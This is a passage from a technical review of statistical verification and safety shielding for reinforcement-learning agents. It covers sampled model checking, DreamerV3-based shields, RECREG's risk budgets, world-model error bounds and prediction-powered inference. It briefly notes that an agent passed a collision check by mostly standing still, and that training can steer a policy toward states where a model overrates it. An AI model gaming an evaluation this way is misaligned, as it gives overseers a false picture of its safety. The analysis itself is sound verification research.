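Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested only whether the probability lies above or below a threshold, which takes far fewer runs than estimating it. They checked neural controllers for three simulated machines: a car climbing out of a valley, a two-legged walking robot and a magnet held in the air by an electromagnet. Each run starts from a random state. After each batch of runs, their procedure uses the Clopper-Pearson formula to compute how likely the current answer is to be wrong, and it stops when that probability falls below the allowed error rate δ.

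The car had to reach the hilltop within 4, 7 or 10 seconds, with probability thresholds of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Its checks averaged 2 to 160 runs and took at most 0.2 seconds of computing. The robot had to walk a given distance within five seconds without falling, drifting sideways or tilting by more than 45 degrees. Its checks averaged 6.5 to 160 runs and took at most 0.55 seconds. The robot's network has layers of 400 units, which made it too large for Verisig, then a leading tool for exhaustive verification of neural controllers. Both systems needed the most runs when the true probability was close to the threshold, as with Wald's test.

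Zarei and colleagues state that the answer is wrong with probability at most δ, but their stopping rule doesn't support this. It recomputes an ordinary interval after every batch and stops at the first favourable result, the practice that makes repeated Clopper-Pearson unsound. If the true probability exactly equals the threshold, the procedure still stops eventually, and it gives one of its two answers at least half the time. If the true probability is instead very slightly to the side that makes this answer wrong, the runs barely change, so the error rate is still close to a half or higher. The problem is much smaller away from the threshold. When Zarei and colleagues repeated each check 100 times, at least 98 of the answers agreed, though this is a weaker test than comparing the answers with the truth.

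The answers are less clear than the run counts. According to the text, the car reaches the hilltop within ten seconds with a probability above 0.9, but the entries in the results table are consistent with one another only if the probability is below 0.9.

Deep SMC needs a formal model of the environment, which most reinforcement learning benchmarks don't have. PyDSMC avoids this requirement by using Gymnasium, the standard Python interface for such benchmarks. Gymnasium requires only a function that starts an episode and one that carries out an action and returns the result. Gros and colleagues could therefore check agents in environments ranging from Atari games to simulated robots.

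They also compared their measurements with the training curve, the plot of average score against training time that many papers give as their only evidence of performance. They paused training at regular points, ran the current agent separately, and computed a 95% confidence interval for its score. On Racetrack, on a small gridworld and on a simulated running robot, the training curve mostly lay outside the measured interval, and the measured value mostly lay outside the curve's interval.

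The gap arises because, during training, the agent takes some actions at random to explore, each point on the curve comes from few episodes, and the policy changes while those episodes are being played. This last cause violates the requirement that the policy be fixed, so the curve averages over many different Markov chains. Someone who deploys the agent from the highest point of the curve may therefore get one that performs well below the best that training produced. Gros and colleagues did find cases in which the curve was accurate, but they describe them as rare and say they had to search for them.

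Measuring several properties at once helps too. The gridworld agent described earlier would have passed a check of collisions alone, since its collision interval was 0.0 to 0.0. But it reached the goal in only 49% of runs, and its episodes averaged 112 of a possible 144 steps. Gros and colleagues conclude that it often stood still until time ran out.

### Imagined futures as a shield

These methods check an agent before deployment, in a supplied simulator. A shield has to judge each action as it comes up, from the agent's current state, and many environments have no simulator for looking ahead. Even with a simulator, searching exhaustively is slow. Bounded Prescience Shielding, an earlier method for Atari games, may have to search every sequence of actions in the game emulator. With 18 actions, looking five steps ahead means searching almost 1.9 million sequences.

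In approximate model-based shielding (2023), Goodall and Belardinelli replaced the emulator with DreamerV3's world model and the search with sampling. They trained three components besides the world model and the ordinary "task" policy. The first is the cost head described earlier, which predicts a cost $C$ for states that violate the rule. The second is a backup policy, trained only to keep the predicted cost low. The third is a pair of safety critics, networks that estimate the total future cost of following the task policy from a given latent state. The shield uses the lower of their two estimates because critics trained this way tend to overestimate, which would make the shield too cautious.

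Before each action, the shield works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the latest image into a latent state, and the task policy proposes an action.
2. From that latent state, the world model generates 512 futures of 15 steps each. Every future begins with the proposed action and continues with the task policy.
3. For each future, the shield adds up the predicted costs, with later costs discounted, and adds the critics' estimate for what happens after the last step.
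4. It counts the future as safe if the total is below $\gamma^{29} C$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A violation at step 30 would cost exactly that much, and an earlier one would cost more.
5. If at least 99% of the futures are safe, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses.

Since 99% of 512 is 506.88, at least 507 futures have to be safe and at most five may fail. The 99% threshold comes from a tolerated failure rate of $\Delta = 0.1$ and a safety margin of 0.09, which has to cover both sampling error and error in the world model. Goodall and Belardinelli's proof gives half of the margin to each and uses Hoeffding's bound for the sampling half, which yields a confidence of only about 75% per check with 512 runs. The Clopper-Pearson bound is much tighter here. With five failures in 512 runs, it puts the failure rate inside the model below about 2%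 at 95% confidence, which leaves about eight percentage points for model error. Whether that is enough depends on how closely each predicted step matches the real one, which the next section covers.

The shield uses critics because long rollouts accumulate errors. Critics extend the look-ahead from 15 steps to 30 without generating more states, but a critic outputs an average, while SMC needs a yes or no from each run. With a discount factor of 0.997, the threshold $\gamma^{29} C$ is about $0.92\,C$. If a future has no violations for 15 steps but ends in a state from which 60% of continuations lead to one, even a perfect critic would give it a cost of at most $0.6\,C$, and the shield would count it as safe. The share of "safe" futures therefore estimates 15-step safety with a rough filter for the next 15 steps, and the statistical bounds cover only the first 15.

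Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on five Atari games, with rules such as "don't crash the car" in the racing game Enduro and "lose neither energy nor a life" in KungFuMaster. Each agent trained for ten million steps, and the counts below include every violation during training.

| Game | Violations, DreamerV3 alone | Violations, with penalty | Violations, with shield | Best score, alone | Best score, with shield |
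|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

("With penalty" is a version of DreamerV3 that subtracts violations from the reward, with a weight that adapts during training.)

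The shield cut violations by 97% in KungFuMaster and by 92% in DoubleDunk, but by only 21% in Enduro. Two older agents with no world model or safety mechanism, Rainbow (108,000 violations) and IQN (129,012), had fewer violations in Enduro than the shielded agent. Goodall and Belardinelli have no firm explanation but suggest that DreamerV3 may be less suited to that game.

Each number comes from a single training run. Two runs of the same algorithm can differ substantially, so the drop in Assault from 18,745 to 12,638 might not recur in a second run. A 39-fold drop is much harder to attribute to chance. Scores were higher in three of the games, but Goodall and Belardinelli caution that in these games staying safe and scoring points mostly go together. The shield is also trained from scratch along with everything else, so it offers few guarantees early in training.

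### Checking that the agent can still recover

The 2023 shield tests only the task policy, not the backup. It hands over control when the task policy's future looks dangerous, and by then it may be too late for the backup to help. It can also intervene unnecessarily. For example, if a car's task policy brakes too late for a red light, the shield takes over as soon as its simulation shows the violation, even if there is still plenty of road left.

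In RECREG, a later method by Goodall and Belardinelli, the shield still begins each simulated future with the proposed action, but the backup policy chooses every action after that. The shield allows the proposed action if the chance of ever reaching "unsafe" in these futures is small enough. In the example, the car may keep its speed for another step as long as hard braking would still stop it in time. When the shield accepts an action, it has already tested the backup policy from the position that action leads to, so the backup policy can take over there if the shield rejects the next proposal.

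The automaton described earlier defines "unsafe" here, so RECREG can enforce rules that depend on history, such as the 30-step diver rule. In small environments, RECREG tracks the automaton's state explicitly. In the DreamerV3 version, the automaton runs only alongside the real game, where it marks the steps that violate the rule, and the cost head learns to predict those marks from the latent state. The recurrent state must therefore track how long the diver has been aboard, and errors in that count are another kind of model error.

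RECREG also has a risk budget. A shield that tolerates a 1% risk at every step tolerates a great deal over a thousand steps. The user therefore sets a limit $\Delta$ for the whole episode and divides it into shares $\Delta_0, \Delta_1, \Delta_2, \dots$ that add up to at most $\Delta$. The shield accepts an action at step $t$ only if the risk of taking it and then following the backup is below $\Delta_t$. For an episode of known length the shares can be equal. For one without end they can shrink, for example as

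$$\Delta_t = \frac{6\Delta}{\pi^2 (t+1)^2},$$

which sums to $\Delta$ (here $\pi$ is the number, not a policy).

The proof that the budget works is based on the last step $t$ at which the shield accepts a proposed action. After that, only the backup acts, and the check at step $t$ limits the remaining risk to $\Delta_t$. Earlier accepted actions add at most $\Delta_0 + \dots + \Delta_{t-1}$, so the total stays within $\Delta$. If the shield never accepts an action, the backup acts throughout, and the theorem assumes that the backup is safe enough from the start. The proof holds for any task policy.

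However, the argument does not cover one case. Let $\Delta$ be 10%, with shares of 1% for the first step and 9% for the second. Suppose every action in the starting state carries a 9% risk, after which the backup would be perfectly safe. The backup meets the theorem's assumption. The shield rejects the first proposal because 9% exceeds the first share, and the backup then takes the 9% risk itself. On the second step the shield can accept an action with a risk of just under 9%, which brings the total risk to about 17%. The proof does support a limit of $2\Delta$, with up to $\Delta$ for the backup's opening stretch and up to $\Delta$ for the accepted actions. Reserving part of the budget for the opening stretch would restore the original limit.

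Splitting a 5% risk limit equally over 400 steps leaves 0.0125% per step. To confirm a risk that low at 95% confidence, a sampled check would need about 24,000 runs without a violation before every action. Goodall and Belardinelli also find equal shares too cautious in practice. They suggest keeping a running balance instead, from which the shield deducts only the immediate risk of each action it allows.

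### Results in small environments

RECREG's guarantees apply to the tabular case, in which the states are few enough to list. In this case, RECREG has three modes. In exact mode, the shield uses the true transition probabilities. In model-based mode, it estimates them by counting transitions and checks each action in the estimated model, either exactly or by sampling. In model-free mode, it learns the risk of each action directly from experience, without a model or simulated futures. RECREG uses SMC only when it checks actions by sampling in model-based mode.

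All three modes assume that risk shows up within a known number of steps. The model-based guarantee also requires the agent to have tried every action in every state often enough. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that, under this condition and with correct checks, the shielded agent stays within the limit and the task policy converges to the best one the shield allows.

In its exact mode, which uses the true probabilities, the method met the required safety probability in three of four environments, and its shortfall in the other was within the statistical error. The safety probabilities were 0.951 (0.96 required), 1.000 (0.95), 0.997 (0.99) and 0.997 (0.99). In all four environments, it also collected more reward than ProbShield, an earlier shield that also needs the true probabilities and has a formal guarantee.

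The two learning modes were tested on nine tasks. The required safety level for three of these is unclear, because the results table gives 0.99 and the appendix 0.975. If it is 0.99, each mode met the requirement on five of the nine tasks, but if it is 0.975, the model-free mode met it on eight and the model-based mode on six. The clearest failure was a small Pacman game with 8,124 states, where the required level was 0.99. The model-free agent collected most of the available reward but was safe in only 89% of episodes. The model-based agent was safe in 98%, but its average return was only 0.06 out of a possible 1. The exact mode reached 0.997 for safety and 0.995 for return on the same game, so the problem seems to be in learning the risks rather than in the shield's rule.

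The checks in these experiments also used far fewer sampled runs than the theory requires. Goodall and Belardinelli list an allowed error of 0.0005 and a 0.0001 chance of a wrong result. By the formula in their proof, each check would need about 79 million runs, but they used 8,124. The safety levels that the model-based mode reached are therefore an empirical result that the theorem doesn't explain.

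### Results with DreamerV3

The DreamerV3 version again samples 512 futures per action, now over the full 30 steps, or 50 for the diver rule. It rejects an action if more than 1% of them fail, so at most five may fail. The 2023 shield used the same cutoff to enforce a limit of 10%, which left a margin for sampling error. RECREG's limit is itself 1%, so it has no margin, and five failures in 512 are compatible with a true rate of 2%.

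None of the tabular guarantees carries over to these experiments. The risk budget no longer gives a useful bound, because a share of 1% at each of up to 27,000 steps adds up to 270, and a limit on a probability is uninformative once it exceeds 1. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that treating the share as a free setting gives up the formal guarantee. The convergence proof requires the agent to visit every state repeatedly, which can't happen in a latent space of this size. All the safety results also assume an accurate model.

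This time they did five training runs per method, on Seaquest with two rules and on three Safety Gym tasks in which a simulated vehicle drives to a goal past hazards. The "surfacing" rule requires the submarine to surface only with a diver aboard, avoid being hit and never run out of oxygen.

| Task | Violation rate × 10⁻⁴: DreamerV3 alone | 2023 shield | RECREG | Return: DreamerV3 alone | 2023 shield | RECREG |
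|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, surfacing rule | 5.3 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 2,440 | 2,350 | 3,140 |
| Seaquest, diver rule | 17.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2,440 | 2,480 | 2,700 |
| PointGoal1 | 562 | 38 | 50 | 22.2 | 16.7 | 17.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 1,880 | 126 | 213 | 20.6 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| CarGoal1 | 836 | 55 | 37 | 17.4 | 7.3 | 7.6 |

Both shields prevented most violations of the diver rule and over 85% of those in Safety Gym. They made little difference on the surfacing rule, because an agent that plays well already follows it. RECREG had higher returns than the 2023 shield on every task, which fits with it interfering less, but most of the differences are within statistical error. Its violation rate was slightly higher on four of the five tasks. The recovery check and the automaton give RECREG a stronger theoretical basis, but there is so far no sign that, with a neural world model, they make the agent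 safer than the simpler shield does.

The Safety Gym results also show a tradeoff between safety and return that did not appear in the Atari games. A vehicle that avoids hazards takes longer to reach its goals, and on two of the three tasks RECREG earned less than half the unshielded agent's return.

### What the cost depends on

The compute time for a sampled check is roughly the number of runs times the number of steps per run times the time per step, where each step includes a call to the policy and one to the simulator or world model. The number of states affects this total only if it makes the runs longer or each step slower.

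PyDSMC's timings show that the length of the runs strongly affects evaluation time. Evaluating the gridworld agent to the required precision took 249,000 runs and 45 minutes, with a sound method for one of its properties. Evaluating an agent for the Atari game Breakout took only 10,000 runs but more than ten and a half hours. Its episodes lasted about 26,500 steps on average, so the evaluation simulated over nine times as many steps in total as the gridworld one.

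The RECREG experiments compare sampling with exact checking in small environments. The simplest, a data buffer, has 20 states and a look-ahead of 5 steps. The Pacman game has about 400 times as many states and a look-ahead of 20. With sampling at 10,000 runs per check, the agent took about 90 actions per second in the data buffer and 27 in Pacman. This slowdown of a little over three times is close to the fourfold increase in look-ahead and far smaller than the increase in states. Exact checking slowed down more, from about 1,300 actions per second to 250, but was still nine times faster than sampling in Pacman. When a model is small enough to write down as a table, sampling is both slower and less precise than exact checking.

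The exact check can't be done at all with a neural world model. Before each action, RECREG simulates 512 futures of 30 steps each, or 15,360 model steps. The diver rule needs 50 steps per future, or 25,600 in total. A graphics processor can advance all 512 futures at once, but the steps within each future must run in sequence. Until the processor is full, a longer horizon therefore adds more delay than extra runs do. In the Seaquest experiments, training with either shield took about twice as long as with DreamerV3 alone.

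## From the model's failure rate to the world's

A sampled check inside DreamerV3 estimates how often the policy fails in DreamerV3, but anyone who wants to deploy the policy needs to know how often it fails in the real environment. Write $p_{\text{model}}$ for the failure probability in the world model, $p_{\text{real}}$ for the failure probability in the environment, and $\hat p$ for the share of sampled runs that fail. By the triangle inequality,

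$$|\hat p - p_{\text{real}}| \;\le\; |\hat p - p_{\text{model}}| + |p_{\text{model}} - p_{\text{real}}|.$$

More runs shrink the sampling error, $|\hat p - p_{\text{model}}|$, but not the gap between $p_{\text{model}}$ and $p_{\text{real}}$, which comes from the model's own errors. After a billion runs, an analyst would know $p_{\text{model}}$ to about four decimal places but would have learned nothing about how far it is from $p_{\text{real}}$.

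### How errors in single steps add up

The standard bound on this gap is the simulation lemma, which Goodall and Belardinelli adapt to bounded safety from Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on reinforcement learning. The lemma starts from the error in a single step, measured by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

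In the Seaquest example, the game repeats the controller's previous action with probability 0.25, and in the state described earlier it executes "up" with probability 0.675. Suppose a world model has learned a repeat probability of 0.22 but is otherwise correct. It then executes "up" with probability 0.78 × 0.9 = 0.702, so the total variation distance in that state is 0.027.

Now suppose the distance is at most $\alpha$ in every state, and imagine running the model and the environment side by side from the same starting point. Two distributions at distance $\alpha$ have $1-\alpha$ of their probability in common. One can therefore draw the two next states together, each with its own correct probabilities, so that they coincide with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If they coincide, both systems are again in the same state and the argument applies to the next step. The two runs agree for all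 $T$ steps with probability at least $(1-\alpha)^T$. Runs that agree throughout either both break the rule or both keep it, so only the remaining runs can contribute to the gap:

$$|p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{model}}| \;\le\; 1-(1-\alpha)^T \;\le\; T\alpha.$$

No better bound is possible in general. If every step in an environment carries a chance $\alpha$ of an unrecoverable crash, and the model has never learned about the crash, then $p_{\text{model}}$ is 0 and $p_{\text{real}}$ is exactly $1-(1-\alpha)^T$. If every state in the Seaquest example had an error of 0.027, $T\alpha$ would be 0.81 over 30 steps, and the exact expression would be 0.56. An error of about three percentage points in the crash probability can therefore make the guarantee almost worthless.

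### The 2023 shield's margin

The 2023 shield looked $T = 30$ steps ahead with a safety margin of $\varepsilon = 0.09$. The theorem that Goodall and Belardinelli prove for a learned model requires $\alpha \le \varepsilon/T = 0.003$ in every state. For Seaquest, the learned repeat probability would have to lie between about 0.247 and 0.253, with no other errors at all. If the condition holds, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the real probability with confidence $1-\delta$, provided that

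$$N \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

With 512 futures, $\delta = 2e^{-N\varepsilon^2/2} \approx 0.25$, which corresponds to the 75% confidence mentioned earlier. If the dynamics were perfect, the whole margin could go to sampling error, and $\delta$ would be $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2} \approx 0.0005$. Reserving half of the margin for model error divides the exponent by four, which raises the allowed chance of a wrong result about 500-fold.

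Even this is slightly too generous, because one step of the proof does not hold. The proof averages the state distributions of the model and the environment over all time steps and bounds the gap between the averages by $T\alpha/2$, but whether a run stays safe depends on the whole trajectory. In the crash example with $\alpha = 0.003$, the environment crashes within 30 steps with probability 8.6%, while the averaged distributions differ by only about half that. Model error alone can therefore use up nearly all of the 0.09 margin. To leave half of the margin for sampling, $\alpha$ must be at most 0.0015.

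The tighter Clopper-Pearson bound leaves eight percentage points for model error, which allows an $\alpha$ of about 0.0027 over 30 steps. In RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli tolerate a failure rate of only 1% per check. Keeping the model error to one percentage point would require an $\alpha$ of about 0.0003 over 30 steps, or 0.0002 for the 50-step diver rule.

Replacing sampling with a proof about the same network would not lower the bound on $p_{\text{real}}$. Suppose someone used an exhaustive abstraction of the world model to prove that $p_{\text{model}}$ is at most 0.1%. With $\alpha = 0.003$, the bound on $p_{\text{real}}$ would still be 9.1%. Sampling gives the same 0.1% bound, at 95% confidence, after 3,000 clean runs. The proof would make that 0.1% bound certain but would not reduce the other nine percentage points.

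### Why nobody can check the condition

Goodall and Belardinelli call the every-state condition "quite strong" and suggest that it may only have to hold in states that matter for safety. The side-by-side argument supports a weaker condition. The gap depends on how likely the two runs are to diverge at each step, so $T\alpha$ can be replaced by the average error in the states the policy reaches at each step, summed over the $T$ steps. If the model is completely wrong about some state, but only one run in 10,000 ever visits it, that state adds at most 0.0001 to the gap.

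Even this average cannot be measured for a neural world model. Measuring a total variation distance directly requires many next states sampled from the same state. DreamerV3's recurrent state practically never repeats, so an agent sees only one next state for each state, and one sample gives very little information about the distribution it came from.

Goodall and Belardinelli use DreamerV3 in the hope that a low training loss means a small $\alpha$, since the loss penalises differences between the dynamics predictor's distribution and the encoder's. They prove that the divergence between the underlying game states can't exceed the divergence between latent states. The proof assumes that the latent state preserves everything in the history that is relevant to the state of the game, which is also hard to check.

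The loss is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, and by Pinsker's inequality a divergence of $K$ nats (a unit of information) guarantees a total variation distance of at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. For this bound to guarantee $\alpha \le 0.003$, $K$ would have to be at most 0.000018 nats. Hafner and colleagues switch this part of DreamerV3's loss off whenever it falls below 1 nat, because reducing it further could make the latent states easy to predict but uninformative. At 1 nat, Pinsker's bound on the distance is 0.71, far above the 0.003 required. The true distance could be far smaller, but this loss stops reducing it once the divergence falls below 1 nat.

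When the states are few enough to list, an agent can estimate each transition probability by counting, and Goodall and Belardinelli work out how much data that takes. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the estimate for one state is within $\alpha$ of the truth, with probability $1-\delta$, once the agent has tried each action there at least

$$\frac{|S|^2}{\alpha^2}\,\ln\frac{2|A||S|}{\delta}$$

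times. (Actions that the policy almost never picks don't count.) The crude hand-made model of Seaquest had 8,000 states and 18 actions. For $\alpha = 0.003$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula asks for about $10^{14}$ visits per action in every state.

Goodall and Belardinelli note that $|S|$ can shrink to the number of possible next states, which is four in a typical gridworld. This lowers the requirement to about 14 million visits per action, or two trillion steps over all 144,000 combinations of state and action. The Atari agents trained for ten million steps. A sharper formula would lower the figure, but not to ten million, because estimating a probability of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.003 takes about 21,000 visits, or three billion steps in total.

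### How far world models miss measured success rates

One can also measure the gap in failure rates directly, without considering individual steps, by running the same policies in the world model and in a reference environment and comparing success rates. (The gap in success rates is the same size.) Several robotics groups did this in 2026 with video world models, which predict what a robot's cameras will see after each action. Testing policies on a physical robot is slow, so a model that gave the same results would save a lot of work.

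*PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ran each of eight robot-arm policies from the same 300 starting situations in its world model and in LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, 2026) compared its world model with RoboTwin, another physics simulator, using five training checkpoints of one policy and 200 starts for each checkpoint.

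In *Inertial Video World Models*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four policies on opening and closing drawers in their own model and four others, with 18 runs per policy and task. They compared the results with physical-robot success rates from an earlier benchmark, SIMPLER.

| World model | Reference | Runs in the model | Average gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeSim | physics simulator (LIBERO) | 8 policies × 300 | 2.8 |
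| General video model fine-tuned on LIBERO | physics simulator (LIBERO) | 8 policies × 300 | 8.3 |
| Pelican-Sim 1.0, as trained | physics simulator (RoboTwin) | 5 policies × 200 | 8.6 |
| Pelican-Sim 1.0, after 1,000 extra RoboTwin runs | physics simulator (RoboTwin) | 5 policies × 200 | 2.4 |
| InertialWorld (Gao and colleagues' model) | physical robot | 4 policies × 36 | 15.1 |
| WorldGym, the closest rival | physical robot | 4 policies × 36 | 20.6 |
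| DriftWorld, the furthest off | physical robot | 4 policies × 36 | 42.1 |

The gaps against a physical robot are the largest, but also the noisiest. With 18 runs per policy and task, even a perfect model would be off by about eight points on average from sampling error alone. Some of the 15.1-point gap is therefore sampling error, but no one can separate it from the model's error because the physical results are aggregates rather than matched runs.

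The gaps measured against simulators are cleaner, but they leave out how far the simulators themselves differ from reality. Pelican-Sim also had an easier test than the other models, because the policy acted in RoboTwin and the world model only replayed the same actions. A wrong image could therefore never lead the policy into a wrong action. In the other two studies, the policy reacted to the generated images.

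A person or a model also has to judge from the generated video whether the robot succeeded. For Pelican-Sim, a vision-language model did this, and its verdict matched that of a majority of human annotators on 91.4% of generated videos. When about half of the runs succeed, its false successes and false failures can largely cancel out. If only one run in a thousand failed, nearly every mistake would be a false alarm, and at a similar error rate the false alarms would far outnumber the real failures. The cost head that DreamerV3-based shields use to recognise violations has the same problem.

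A small gap between average failure rates can hide many disagreements on individual runs. If the model fails where the reference succeeds on 10% of all starts, and succeeds where the reference fails on another 8%, the failure rates differ by only two percentage points, but the model is wrong about 18% of starts.

The best of these models already work well for choosing between policies. PrimeSim ranked all eight policies in the same order as LIBERO, and Pelican-Sim ranked its five checkpoints in the same order as RoboTwin after 200 extra runs. But a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, needs a gap that is small compared with the failure rate it claims. The smallest gap in the table, 2.4 points, is more than twice RECREG's 1% limit and 24 times a failure rate of one in a thousand. Civil aviation aims for fewer than about one catastrophic failure in a billion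 flying hours.

All of the PrimeSim policies fail often, between 15% and 71% of the time in LIBERO. The absolute gap may well shrink for a policy that hardly ever fails, since both rates are then close to zero, but none of the three studies tested such a policy. In the PrimeSim study, however, the fine-tuned video model's errors were largest for the three strongest policies. For the best one, it erred on the side of caution, giving a failure rate of about 33% instead of 15%.

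The gaps can be this small because most errors in the generated images have no bearing on whether the bowl ends up on the plate. The simulation lemma counts every difference between model and world, relevant or not, so it can be far too pessimistic about a particular property. A generated image is practically never identical to the real one, so the total variation distance between the images is close to 1 at every step and the lemma guarantees nothing. The errors also accumulate. In PrimeSim rollouts of one to two minutes, a standard measure of image accuracy fell by 18 decibels between the first and last few seconds in an earlier version of the model, and by 6 decibels with the best memory design.

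### Models that predict only one future

SMC needs a world model that gets the probabilities of different futures right, but a model can predict recorded videos well without doing so. Gao and colleagues describe their model as deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same next image from the same state and action. If the policy is also deterministic, 10,000 runs from one start are all identical, and $p_{\text{model}}$ is either 0 or 1. If a real gripper drops the object one time in ten, a model that always predicts a firm grip has an error of at least 0.1 at that step, and more runs of the model will not show it.

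Common training methods push models in this direction. Lee, Agarwal and Suh (2026) train the model in *Beckmann World Models* partly by squared error against the one recorded future. They note that this can suppress valid alternatives when the future is uncertain, so accuracy on recorded videos doesn't show that the predicted spread is right. Their model still estimated average policy scores on a simulated pushing task to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But an average score can be accurate even when the model misses the rare bad outcomes that matter for a safety check.

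### Correcting the model with real runs

A modest number of real runs can correct a model's bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining a few true measurements with many cheap predictions. The analyst draws starting situations at random from the distribution of interest. From $n$ of them, the policy runs once in reality and once in a matching simulation. From $N$ others it runs only in simulation. If $Y_i$ is the real result and $f_i$ the simulated one, with 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the simplest version of the estimate is

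$$\hat p_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i).$$

The sum over the pairs, which Badithela and colleagues call the rectifier, estimates the gap between simulation and reality and removes it. The expected value is $\mathbb{E}[f] + \mathbb{E}[Y] - \mathbb{E}[f] = \mathbb{E}[Y]$, which is $p_{\text{real}}$ however bad the simulator is. A bad simulator costs precision instead, as the variance shows:

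$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_{\text{PPI}}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)}{n}.$$

Extra simulations shrink only the term $\operatorname{Var}(f)/N$. Once that term is negligible, the precision depends only on the pairs, and the method is more precise than $n$ real runs alone only if $\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)$ is smaller than $\operatorname{Var}(Y)$. When $Y$ and $f$ have equal variances, this requires a correlation above 0.5.

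The guarantee also depends on the method used to compute the interval. Badithela and colleagues use the betting approach behind the confidence sequences described earlier, so their intervals are sound for any number of runs. In their comparison, the coverage of a competing method that estimates variance from the data could fall as they added simulations.

In their main experiment, they trained a robot arm to put a tomato on a plate, then tested it with about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, allowing for partial success. With 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.160. Reaching that width with real trials alone would have taken roughly 80 objects, so the simulations reduced the hardware testing needed by about a quarter. With $\pi_0$,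 a general-purpose robot policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. The benefit levelled off after about 500 extra simulations.

They then removed the hardest of the four starting positions from the $\pi_0$ test. The correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared.

A simulator helps only by identifying which starts are more dangerous. Suppose that every start carries the same 1% risk and that the world model is perfect. Whether a particular run fails is then pure chance, both in reality and in the model. With one simulated run per start, the real result $Y$ and the simulated result $f$ differ in about 2% of pairs, so $\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)$ is twice $\operatorname{Var}(Y)$, and the analyst would do better to ignore the model. Averaging many simulated runs for each start, as Badithela and colleagues did with slightly shifted starting positions, removes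 the added variance but still can't reduce it below $\operatorname{Var}(Y)$ when all starts are equally risky.

The method assumes that the paired and the extra starts come from the same distribution, and that the policy and the simulator stay fixed. The first assumption was only roughly true in the robot experiments, since the extra objects came from a library of 3D models that the researchers had filtered to resemble the real ones.

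Badithela and colleagues used a physics simulator and left learned video models to future work, but the formula does not depend on the kind of simulator. With a world model, the analyst would have to keep the real runs out of its training data, because a model that has memorised them will look more accurate than it is. The analyst would also need new pairs after every change to the model or the policy, especially because training can steer a policy towards states where the model overestimates the policy's performance.

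### What 100 matching pairs allow

Low failure rates take a lot of pairs. Suppose an analyst runs 100 and the two results agree every time. By the zero-failure formula, the true mismatch rate can still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/100}$, or about 3%, at 95% confidence. Every real failure is either a failure in the model too or a mismatch, so

$$p_{\text{real}} \;\le\; p_{\text{model}} + 0.03.$$

If a million simulated runs put $p_{\text{model}}$ at 0.1%, adding the 3% allowance for mismatches gives a limit of 3.1% for the real system. If none of the 100 real runs failed, those runs alone would give a limit of 3%, so the simulated runs do not improve the limit. Reducing the allowance to 0.1% takes about 3,000 matching pairs, but about 3,000 real runs without a failure would establish a 0.1% limit without the model.

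The model is more useful when failures are common and it predicts them correctly. If 10 of the 100 real runs fail, the real runs alone give an upper limit of about 16%. If the model fails in exactly the same 10 runs, and further simulation confirms that $p_{\text{model}}$ is 10%, the limit drops to about 13%.

A world model can also help decide which real tests to run. Badithela and colleagues suggest concentrating real trials where simulation and reality differ most, and a starting state that fails in the model is an obvious candidate for a hardware test. Starting states picked this way don't represent the situations in which the policy will be used, so the analyst has to weight each result to correct for the selection.

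## Rare unsafe events

Plain sampling measures a failure rate by counting failures, so its precision depends on how many turn up. After $N$ runs, the standard error of $\hat p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative error, which for small $p$ is

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{pN}}.$$

A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures at any failure rate. Since $N$ runs produce $pN$ failures on average, this takes 10,000 runs at $p = 0.01$ and $10^8$ runs at $p = 10^{-6}$. In the PyDSMC tests, 10,000 episodes of the Breakout agent took ten and a half hours. At that speed, $10^8$ episodes would take about 12 years.

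In 2013, for example, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show with 95% confidence that they match that rate. If nobody died, the zero-failure bound would require 275 million miles, or twelve and a half years of nonstop driving by 100 cars. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noted that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks, but this would put 10,000 unproven cars on the road.

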